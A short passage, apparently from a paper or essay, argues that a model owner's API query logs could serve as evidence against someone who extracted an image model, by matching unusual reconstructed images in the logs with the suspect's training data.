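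The owner's query logs could provide some of this missing evidence. An attacker who extracts a model through an API has to send the owner every image that the model labels, including the reconstructed ones. If the owner has kept those images and a court obtains the suspect's training data, finding the same unusual images in both would connect the suspect to particular accounts and dates.
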